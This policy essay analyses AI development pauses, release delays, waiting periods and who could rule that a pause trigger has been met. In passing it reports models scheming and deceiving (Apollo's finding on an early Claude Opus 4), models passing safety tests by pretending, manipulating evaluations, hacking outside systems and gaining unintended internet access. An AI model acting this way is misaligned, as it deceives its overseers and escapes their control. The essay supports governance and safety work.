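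*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that release delays may do harm. Suppose a company lets a model automate its research, and the model has goals that nobody intended. It can pass those goals on to its successor. By the time anyone asks whether to release the successor, it may be able to pass the safety tests by pretending, and the company and its government may already depend on it. Letting the first model do the research was the decision that mattered. The delay also widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else has seen, which leaves the public and most of government less able to respond. The post tentatively recommends against delaying a release unless the developer also slows development and internal use.

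This argument depends on AI research speeding up a great deal inside the companies. Someone mainly worried that criminals will use next month's model to attack hospitals should still want the delay. The post concedes that delays probably help against misuse in the short term. It also concedes that a release lets rivals use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, which it calls plausibly the biggest downside of releasing. But the argument does show that a release delay cannot substitute for a pause. The US government's 2026 restrictions on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable have the same limit. The export control on Fable may have kept some of Anthropic's own staff from using it, but according to the post, it did not delay development.

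### How research gains pile up when only training stops

A halt that covers only training has a similar gap. Researchers can keep looking for better algorithms and data, mostly in small experiments, and save what they find until large runs resume. Lifland calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of improvements that nobody has yet used in a full-size model.

Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, which is within the range researchers have measured. If governments halted large training runs for 16 months but let research continue, a developer could afterwards match its old result with a quarter of the computing. Its first new run on the same number of chips would be roughly equivalent to a run four times as large using the old methods. The actual gain would probably be smaller, since some methods that work in small experiments fail at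 full scale, and nobody could find out which until the halt ended. It would be larger if the developer also installed more chips during the halt.

So a training-only pause could be most dangerous when it ends and several developers apply their improved training methods at once. Lifland adds that these methods are much easier to steal than a data centre, and that a country outside the agreement could use them immediately. For both reasons, the AI Futures Project prefers measures that slow the research itself, although inspectors would then have to see what companies do with all their computing power.

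### Apollo's advice against an early Claude Opus 4

The best-documented case of an evaluator advising against a deployment appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company's first to include a detailed assessment of alignment. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company (Fortune, 2025). Apollo gave this advice because that version schemed so often when deceiving people helped it reach a goal.

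Anthropic replied that it had found similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of the behaviour to that version being far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up, a fault Anthropic had not yet fixed. It worked on the fault and released a later version in May 2025, apparently without asking Apollo to test the finished model.

Apollo's advice concerned one version of one model and bound nobody, and Anthropic alone decided when the objection no longer applied. Other developers had no reason to stop anything. Outsiders could test the finished model once it was on sale, which they cannot do with a training run. Apollo had also advised against internal use of the early version, but outsiders could not check whether staff had stopped using it. They knew about the advice only because Anthropic published it, at a time when critics were faulting Google and OpenAI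 for late or missing safety reports.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came closer to a real stop because they covered training. On 18 August the company announced that it would halt some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). A broader pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

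On the first of the six points, the September pause would have satisfied a fairly strict agreement. On most of the others, it was like a release delay. It applied to one developer, which chose to stop and when to restart, and it lasted 11 days. To confirm the pause, an outsider would have needed OpenAI's records of every large job on its chips, including rented ones. Watching the data centres from outside would not have been enough, because a company that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers, and its power use may hardly change.

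The September pause also shows how easily one company can act when it controls the trigger, the evidence and the decision. Under a multilateral agreement, OpenAI would have had to persuade a competitor that limited internet access was serious.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress by January.

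The delay covers that model's pretraining rather than all of Anthropic's research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes. It can keep improving its existing models and the methods for the next one, so any gains it makes by January will go into the delayed run.

News reports described the announcement in different ways. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. A company can pause releases or postpone training without doing the other. Another developer that had promised to stop once Anthropic stopped could not have told from the headlines which Anthropic had done, and its promise might depend on the difference.

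Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic has begun to admit, could check part of this by looking at the job schedule to see whether a pretraining run had begun. It would be harder to confirm that the company had given anything up, because evaluators would need planning documents from before the announcement showing that the run would otherwise have started in November. Training runs also slip for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or failed experiments, and a company could present such a delay as a sacrifice.

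Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point about the commercial race, although Anthropic's shares rose nearly 16% on the day, so investors do not seem to have expected much harm. The delay looks much weaker as a way of postponing dangerous capabilities.

### How a waiting period works

In the same essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. He also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Häggström (2026) quotes both passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He considers the 14 days absurdly inadequate and objects that Anthropic will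 not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

Unlike a release delay, a waiting period can let a company sell a new model at once while requiring its own researchers to keep using the old one. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because the public would see what a model can do before that model starts to build its successor.

The most concrete design is by annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It would work as follows:

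1. A legislature sets a minimum wait, perhaps 10 days at first and rising to 90.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model as it stands at that moment.
3. The developer computes a hash of each checkpoint it may want to use and files it with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. If a single number in the model changes, so does the hash, but nobody can rebuild the model from it.
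4. Until the wait is over, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. They may continue to train it.
5. After the wait, they may use it for other work, including research on the next model.

In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for one purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the exception.

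Training continues during the wait because, if every saved checkpoint stopped the run, developers would save as few as possible and testers would have less to examine. A halt would also let unused research gains build up. The wait might need to grow over time, because ten days of testing could miss faults that appear only when a model works for weeks, remembers earlier tasks or cooperates with many copies of itself.

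The rule applies to a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Somebody has to decide what counts as substantial, so the design also has a trigger, though a small one. A developer that wrongly said its model was not covered would face a penalty. A wrong finding would do much less harm than in a pause agreement, because one company would lose a few weeks' use of one model.

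The hash proves that those exact weights existed when the developer filed it, without revealing the model, but it can't show that nobody used them afterward. To verify that, Lifland explains, an auditor must check that none of the company's internal jobs runs a restricted model. The auditor must also tell internal work from customers' work, because a company could pose as its own customer, send research tasks to the model it has just released, and bring the results back in. It could use a competitor's new model in the same way. These checks work only if the auditor knows about every chip the company uses.

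Anthropic's version is in one respect harder to check than annawang's. Her rule forbids everything except safety testing, so an auditor who finds an engineer using the new model to write ordinary code has found a violation. Anthropic forbids only research aimed at improving capabilities. Its staff may use the model for safety research or security during the 14 days, so an evaluator would have to decide which kind of work each job was, and many experiments are both safety and capabilities research.

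### How much time these measures would buy

Two sets of estimates appeared within days of Amodei's essay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave the AI Futures Project's figures for the waiting periods and the delayed training run. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's latest model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive.

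| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
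| Wait of 14 days | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. For the longer wait, he assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. For the 14-day wait, he assumes that Anthropic's experiment continues throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. If Anthropic drops the experiment after two models, the effect will be much smaller.

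The waiting-period estimates differ mainly because they measure the delay to different milestones. A wait makes researchers use a slightly older model, so the next model arrives slightly later, and then researchers have to wait for that one too. These delays accumulate, so later milestones are delayed more. This is why a 14-day wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks but superintelligence by 37 days. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but they come from one model and should not count as independent confirmation.

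Gould and Bostock also explain why the delay isn't longer. During each wait, research continues with the best model that has already completed its own wait, which is only a little worse. Häggström's cruder calculation ignores this. He assumed six more generations of Claude before the point of no return, with no progress during each 14-day wait, and got 84 days. The modelled delay to superintelligence is 37 days, less than half of that.

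The pretraining delay has so little effect because it happens only once and research continues during it. If Lifland is right, Anthropic would recover all but two or three days of a six-week delay by starting later with better methods. He thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect, but even if the effect were three times as large, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only six to nine days.

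For comparison, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would gain a year. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, which is campaigning for such caps, so a reader might discount the figure a little. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), from the same group, judge caps to be about as good as, or slightly better than, rules that make researchers use older models, and would ideally combine the two. A freeze is a stricter version of the older-model rules, under which no model above a set capability level may do AI research.

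The exact number of days is unreliable because the model describes a process that has barely begun. The ranking of the measures is more believable because it follows from how much research each one leaves unaffected. Gould and Bostock point out that, on these estimates, neither Amodei's delay nor his waiting period comes near the extra year or two he hoped to gain.

A waiting period has the most effect if AI research accelerates sharply, because much more progress then happens in 60 days, and very little effect if it does not. The AI Futures Project noticed this about its own proposal for a nine-month lag. If the parties to an agreement disagree about the danger, a government that doubts it could still accept the rule, as it could a conditional pause, because it would expect to lose little. Nobody would have to decide whether the acceleration had begun.

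### The case for release delays

Release delays are still useful. A developer can start one in an afternoon, without a treaty or a competitor's consent, and can end it just as quickly if the alarm turns out to be false. The developer loses some revenue but keeps its staff and research. Anyone can see whether the model is on sale. A delay also works directly against misuse by outsiders, because software companies can repair weaknesses the new model has found before attackers can use the model.

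Release delays also give people practice in making the decision a pause would depend on. Somebody has to read incomplete test results, say that a model is too dangerous to use, and keep to that judgment when colleagues point out the losses it will cause. Apollo did the first part of this in 2025. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now, but they all want moderate trials immediately so that institutions learn how to do it. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day experiment partly for this reason, though he thinks the wait is far too short.

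Practice on one's own model is easier than an actual pause, however, because the company has seen all the evidence and can change its mind. The parties to a pause would have to accept a finding about someone else's model, often without seeing the evidence. Developers could make the practice more realistic by agreeing beforehand to publish an evaluator's advice and reasons, and to let the same evaluator test the repaired model before release. Anthropic did the first with Apollo, and the second would have delayed its release by perhaps a few weeks.

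## Who could decide that a trigger has been met

Before they sign, the parties to a pause have to agree whose finding they will accept about a competitor's model. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett made the first systematic attempt to set out the choices in 2023, in *Coordinated Pausing*. The trigger in their scheme is a failed test for dangerous capabilities, and they describe four ways to run it:

1. Voluntary pausing: developers publish their test results before a release, outside researchers comment on them, and each developer decides for itself whether to stop. Only public pressure and whistleblowers push it to do so.
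2. A pausing agreement: the developers sign a contract. An outside tester examines their models, a developer whose model fails tells the others, and all of them pause or pay a penalty. An arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, settles disputes.
3. A mutual auditor: every developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause whenever that auditor reports a failed test, whoever's model it was.
4. Required pausing: a law obliges developers to submit their models for testing and to pause after a failure. A regulator can fine them, and it asks other developers to suspend similar work.

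Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least. They thought a mutual auditor came close to the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. They also thought the law should eventually require pausing.

Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic roughly practise voluntary pausing. No group of developers has signed a pausing agreement. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organisation that could serve as mutual auditor, ARC Evals, which is now called METR. METR has assessed Anthropic from the inside, but it cannot order anyone to stop. Members of Congress have introduced a bill with some elements of required pausing.

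All four versions work best among companies that share a legal system. A pause that includes China needs at least two more candidates: a joint body of rival states and an international organisation.

### The developer itself

A developer knows more about its model than anyone else. It has the raw test results and the training records, and its staff know which tests were weak. It can also stop its own work without new powers, as OpenAI's September pause showed.

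A company may know about a danger and still not act on it, though. On 29 September The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, from the same week, laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A board that has held out such a valuation to investors, even while warning them of such risks, is badly placed to judge borderline evidence. Alaga and Schuett add that a developer running its own tests may design them so that its models stay below the threshold, perhaps without meaning to.

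The case for letting developers decide is that an outsider would be slower, and that a company that fears an outsider's verdict may stop looking hard for dangers in its own models. This is a good reason to let developers stop their own training whenever they like, but a poor reason to let one developer's finding bind the rest. Alaga and Schuett worry that a company in the lead could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors, and they rely on open test methods and whistleblowers to prevent this.

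### What the White House accord covers

The US government has nonetheless left the judgement with the developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. That day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

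Each company commits itself to four layers of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the wording:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
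2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the control teams and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Unlike a release delay, the accord covers training as well as release. But the outside auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with controls designed to do very little. None of the four layers sets a level of capability or risk at which work must stop. Self-improvement is not among the named areas, although the phrase "areas like" could include it.

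Nobody outside a company can order a stop under these terms. Inside the company, the board committee could presumably tell managers to halt a training run, since boards already have that authority, but the accord refers only to problems being "remediated". The committee's independence also varies by company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors. The other five companies can also carry on whatever one company's committee decides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed while OpenAI's September training pause was still in force, but nothing in the four layers would have required that pause.

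The accord creates no new regulatory requirements either. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reports. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to Basu. Amodei seems right. If the companies keep their word, each will have an outside auditor and a group of directors used to reading safety reports, and a later law could give those people legal powers. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and those meetings would be an obvious place to agree on a trigger.

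### The developers jointly

Together, the leading developers have nearly all the evidence an adjudicator would want. OpenAI's leaders came close to backing joint decisions in November, when they proposed shared limits. A pausing agreement would give the companies power over each other through a contract. Alaga and Schuett point out that a court often can't force a company to keep a promise to pause, so a developer could continue training and pay the penalty. Tying penalties to revenue would make breaking the promise more expensive.

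The companies would also be judging their competitors. A developer that has fallen behind gains from a pause because it can catch up on whatever the pause doesn't cover, while one about to release a profitable model loses. In the expert survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, having labs scrutinise one another was among the least popular proposals, but it still had mild support on average, scoring 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2.

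Karpf objects to giving company heads this role. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He prefers government enforcement, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already be much tougher on the industry. A rule that suits Anthropic may still be a good rule, and Karpf himself calls the proposals potentially good ideas. He objects mainly to who would apply the rule. The companies could help write the trigger without also deciding when it has been met.

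### The antitrust problem

In a joint pause, competitors would agree to hold back a product, which resembles what antitrust law was written to prevent. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Alaga and Schuett warn that US courts may reject the defence that an anticompetitive agreement benefits the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected such a defence from a society of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

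Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's first essay on pacing. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers would ordinarily have to prove that an agreement existed, and several executives saying similar things in public is weak evidence of one. But even a failed suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a pause with each other.

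Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could avoid the problem by making their commitments independently, without discussing them. That works for a company willing to stop whatever the others do, but it works badly for a pledge to stop if others stop, because such a pledge looks much like an offer that a competitor can accept. Anthropic has made this kind of pledge, and the legal risk would grow when a rival took it up.

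A shared auditor reduces the antitrust risk because each developer can sign its own contract with the auditor, which then passes on news of a failed test. A government order reduces it further because companies that obey an order are not making an agreement with each other. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for exchanging test results, but it seems a weak basis for agreeing to stop training. American guidance also would not protect anyone in a European court.

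### A shared private auditor

A single auditor working for every developer would apply the same tests and thresholds to all of them and see which was furthest ahead, which no developer can do alone. Its power would again come from contracts in which the developers promised to act on its findings. Alaga and Schuett doubt that companies would risk billions of dollars on one auditor's judgement unless they trusted the auditor, found its tests objective and knew that their main competitors had signed too. They also consider letting each developer choose its own auditor, with all developers stopping if any auditor reported a failed test. The auditors would then have trouble agreeing on a common threshold, and a developer that was behind could welcome a failed test because the pause would let it catch up.

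*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for private auditors. Staff of METR and Apollo Research, who would get some of the work, helped write it. The paper proposes that auditors examine whole companies, including how staff use unreleased models, and it grades audits on four levels by how much confidence the results deserve. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible. So an auditor who reported today that a trigger had not been met would be relying partly on the developer's word.

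Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine the banks heavily. Evaluators at Anthropic would have no such backing. They would also work beside entry-level staff who earn about $400,000 a year. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much to apply for jobs at Anthropic, but if the industry matches its own staff's pay, the evaluators depend on its money. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has over it.

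Brundage and colleagues answer much of this. They would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise private auditors rather than replace them. But the Board's power comes from a statute, which supports Karpf's main point that a private auditor can find the facts but needs a government behind it if a company dislikes them.

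### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project has the most ambitious plan for outside assessors. A government would choose several organisations and give each of them employee-level access to every frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the risk that a given company's operations would create over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling. The group's example is less than 1% existential risk a month.

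That ceiling is far less strict than it sounds. The group supposes that going from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months of research at full speed and carry a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. It thinks regulation might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Assuming three frontier companies, it converts the 40% into roughly 1% per company per month. If the period still lasts 18 months, these figures are consistent, since a 1% monthly risk at each of three companies adds up to a total risk of about 42% (1 − 0.99^54). The group calls the ceiling "enormously high" and contrasts it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

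Using the ceiling on each company to trigger a multilateral pause would not limit the total risk. By the same sum, if a fourth company joined at 1% a month, the total risk over 18 months would pass 50%, although no company had broken the rule. The ceiling would require a company to become safer or slow down, but the parties to a pause would also need a ceiling on the total, and would have to decide how much of it each country could use.

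The plan is attractive because it rewards safety directly. A company could keep going by using a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, and would have to slow down only if such measures weren't enough. The group considers this the ideal form of regulation if governments do it well, but it acknowledges the risks. Companies will push the assessors for lower estimates, and METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates. A hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that their judgement was biased. It is much easier to prove that a company has broken a cap on computing power. The plan therefore looks better suited to a second stage, after assessors have published estimates for a year or two with no consequences attached and people have seen how much the assessors disagree.

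### A national agency

A national agency could compel a company to hand over evidence, punish it for refusing, and draw on secret intelligence. It is also the only candidate in *Coordinated Pausing* with a democratic mandate. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's plan for an agency that could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft before they fly. The rules would cover only large developers training models with more than 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that government be able to "block or deter" the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against overly broad powers.

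For a pause, the government's power over what a company does internally matters more than its control over sales. Amodei would let the government block internal training as well as releases, through a defined administrative process. Such a process normally requires the agency to apply a published standard, give its reasons and let the company respond. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of supporting strict rules to lock in its own dominance, and noted that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

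On 12 June 2026, two days after that article, the government issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide. It had no defined process for blocking a model. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining what had changed. Sexton asks whether officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its falling-out with the Department of War. Even if they weren't, a foreign government watching the episode would have had little reason to trust an American finding about a Chinese model.

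Sexton wants mandatory vetting before release and sees two good options. One is to give the decision to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI could use classified information easily, and everyone would know who was responsible. But its budget is only $15 million, agencies can take years over decisions that AI companies need in months, and the White House could interfere. The other option is to license private Independent Verification Organizations, which might work faster and be less exposed to politics. However, they would be paid by the companies they audit and would find it harder to obtain classified information. Sexton does not choose between the two, and argues that either would require CAISI to have a budget of at least $100 million a year.

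Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, a private verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. This is closer to a power to order a pause than anything in the White House accord, and the bill sensibly separates finding the danger from ordering the halt. But the secretary is a political appointee, and the order, as Sexton describes it, applies to the dangerous model and not to its competitors. He also criticises the bill for not requiring anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block a model.

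US practice remains voluntary. A June executive order asks developers to give the government early access to their newest models and gives the National Security Agency a central role, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). OpenAI's June blueprint also calls for a federal framework, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

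A serious worry about any agency is that it would act too slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act is a reasonable answer, provided that a slower and fuller review follows. An American agency would also have no authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou, and no change in procedure would fix that. It could order a halt in the United States but could not require China to do the same.

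### A joint body of rival states

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) that the two countries can make a pact without trust. She thinks they need to agree only about catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of systems that can copy themselves or build their successors. They would settle in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps slow or pause when those signs appear. The slowdown or pause would begin before a model had the dangerous capability. Her suggested signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, stronger attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual increases in computing.

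Agreeing on the signs beforehand would remove much of the argument, but somebody would still have to judge whether they had appeared. Each government could estimate the other's computing power from its own intelligence. It would be much harder to judge from abroad whether a model had manipulated its evaluations, because the evidence is in the developer's records. Wagman notes that evaluators inside the companies could supply part of the technical machinery but don't solve the problem between rivals.

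The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted the institutions in more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty with an Executive Council at the top. The council's first members are the United States and China, which can admit others later or invite selected countries to join a debate and see the sensitive evidence. The council sets policy, approves inspections at short notice, and must reach consensus on its own initiatives.

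Most of the treaty is an unconditional ban. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal from the start, a limit that some openly available models from 2025 had already exceeded. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but they point out that nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, inspectors from both countries would have to be at the site and approve the work in writing.

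An obvious objection to a joint body is that each government would be judging its own leading companies. The US Treasury Secretary wants American labs to keep their lead, and a government with that aim will be slow to find that its country's leading model has met a trigger. Wagman answers that neither side benefits from a catastrophe. That is true but only partly meets the objection, because two governments that both want to avoid a catastrophe can still disagree about how near it is, especially when the one that is ahead has more to lose by stopping. A joint body is still hard to do without, because only these two governments together can enforce a finding in both countries.

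### An international organisation

A permanent organisation with its own staff and head could be more neutral than a committee of two governments. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. In 2026 leading scientists called for a new international body to coordinate efforts to contain AI risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Such a body would know only what members reported, what its inspectors saw and what intelligence agencies chose to share. It would also need experts on frontier training, most of whom come from a few companies in two countries.

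Scher and colleagues place an organisation of this kind, the Coalition Technical Body, under their Executive Council. Before any training run above 10²² operations, it would receive the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the operations needed. It could then ask for copies of the model. If monitoring revealed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could order a pause in that run or in a class of runs until it judged them safe. So even a treaty built around a ban contains a conditional pause, and in this one an international organisation would decide whether the condition had been met.

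Its director-general would serve a four-year term, renewable once, though the council could dismiss them at any time. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the limits on training operations, unmonitored groups of chips or permitted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is a sensible answer to the complaint that international bodies are too slow, because a technical official can act before governments debate the change.

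Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, however, and as drafted this appears to include its pause orders. The United States or China could therefore refuse to let a monitored run begin, but either could also cancel an order to stop one. A government whose own laboratory had received the order would have the strongest motive to cancel it. Scher and colleagues defend the veto as reflecting where power lies, since no agreement would work without both countries. They are probably right. An organisation that could overrule both governments would be a better adjudicator, but neither seems likely to join it.

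Wide membership would still be useful. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. An organisation that listened to other countries and gave them access to the AI uses that remained legal would make it easier to bring them in.

### The candidates compared

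None of the six candidates has all three of good information, independence and the power to bind everyone. In the most plausible arrangement, a shared auditor or technical body would establish the facts, a joint body would turn them into a finding that both sides accept, and national agencies would order the halt in their own countries. The joint body is the weak point, because a government can still reject facts it finds inconvenient there.

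| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Authority | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | Best for its own model, poor for others | Very low | Full over its own work, none over rivals | Its own sites only |
| The developers jointly | Very good if they share evidence | Low, since each gains or loses from a pause | Contracts, which antitrust law may forbid | Wherever the signatories operate, subject to each country's law |
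| A shared private auditor | Good across companies, but dependent on access | Moderate with strict safeguards, low if the companies can dismiss it | None beyond contracts, unless a law backs it | Possible, if rival governments accept the same auditor |
| A national agency | Good if it has staff, legal access and intelligence | Independent of companies at best, exposed to politics | Strong at home | Almost none |
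| A joint body of rival states | Mixed, because each side guards its secrets | Low for each government, though each checks the other | Strong if both agree | Both countries, and others under pressure from them |
| An international organisation | Depends on reports, inspections and shared intelligence | Potentially the highest | Whatever its members grant and do not veto | Widest |

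## How a decision is reached when the parties disagree

Two governments can accept the same facts about a model and still disagree about whether those facts meet a trigger. Suppose a treaty had adopted Anthropic's self-improvement threshold as its trigger, and the adjudicator had only METR's assessment, with estimates both above and below the threshold. Nobody could have proved from those estimates whether Anthropic had crossed it. Training would have continued if the party asking for a pause had to prove that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and stopped if Anthropic had to prove that it had not.

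### Six rules to agree on beforehand

A pause agreement needs rules on six matters, and each can tilt the result.

| Rule | What it settles | Makes a pause more likely | Makes a pause less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of proof | How sure the adjudicator must be | A realistic possibility of danger is enough | The adjudicator must be almost certain |
| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | The developer | The party asking for a pause |
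| Default | What happens while the question is open | Training stops | Training continues |
| Voting rule | How many members must agree | One | All |
| Deadline | When a decision is due, and what follows if none comes | A pause begins | The complaint lapses |
| Appeal | Who can reopen the finding | The pause holds during the appeal | The appeal suspends the pause |

In most civil cases in England or the United States, a claimant has to show that their version is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The criminal standard of proof would be a poor one for a pause, because there may not be enough evidence to meet it until a dangerous model has already caused harm.

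Whether training continues or stops by default during a dispute determines who gains from delay. If it continues, the developer has a reason to hand over documents late, question every test and ask for more time, whereas a rival that is behind has a reason to prolong the dispute if training stops. A deadline for the decision reduces both incentives, but only if the agreement also specifies what happens when the deadline passes without one. If an appeal suspends the pause, the developer can keep training until the appeal is decided, which weakens the deadline.

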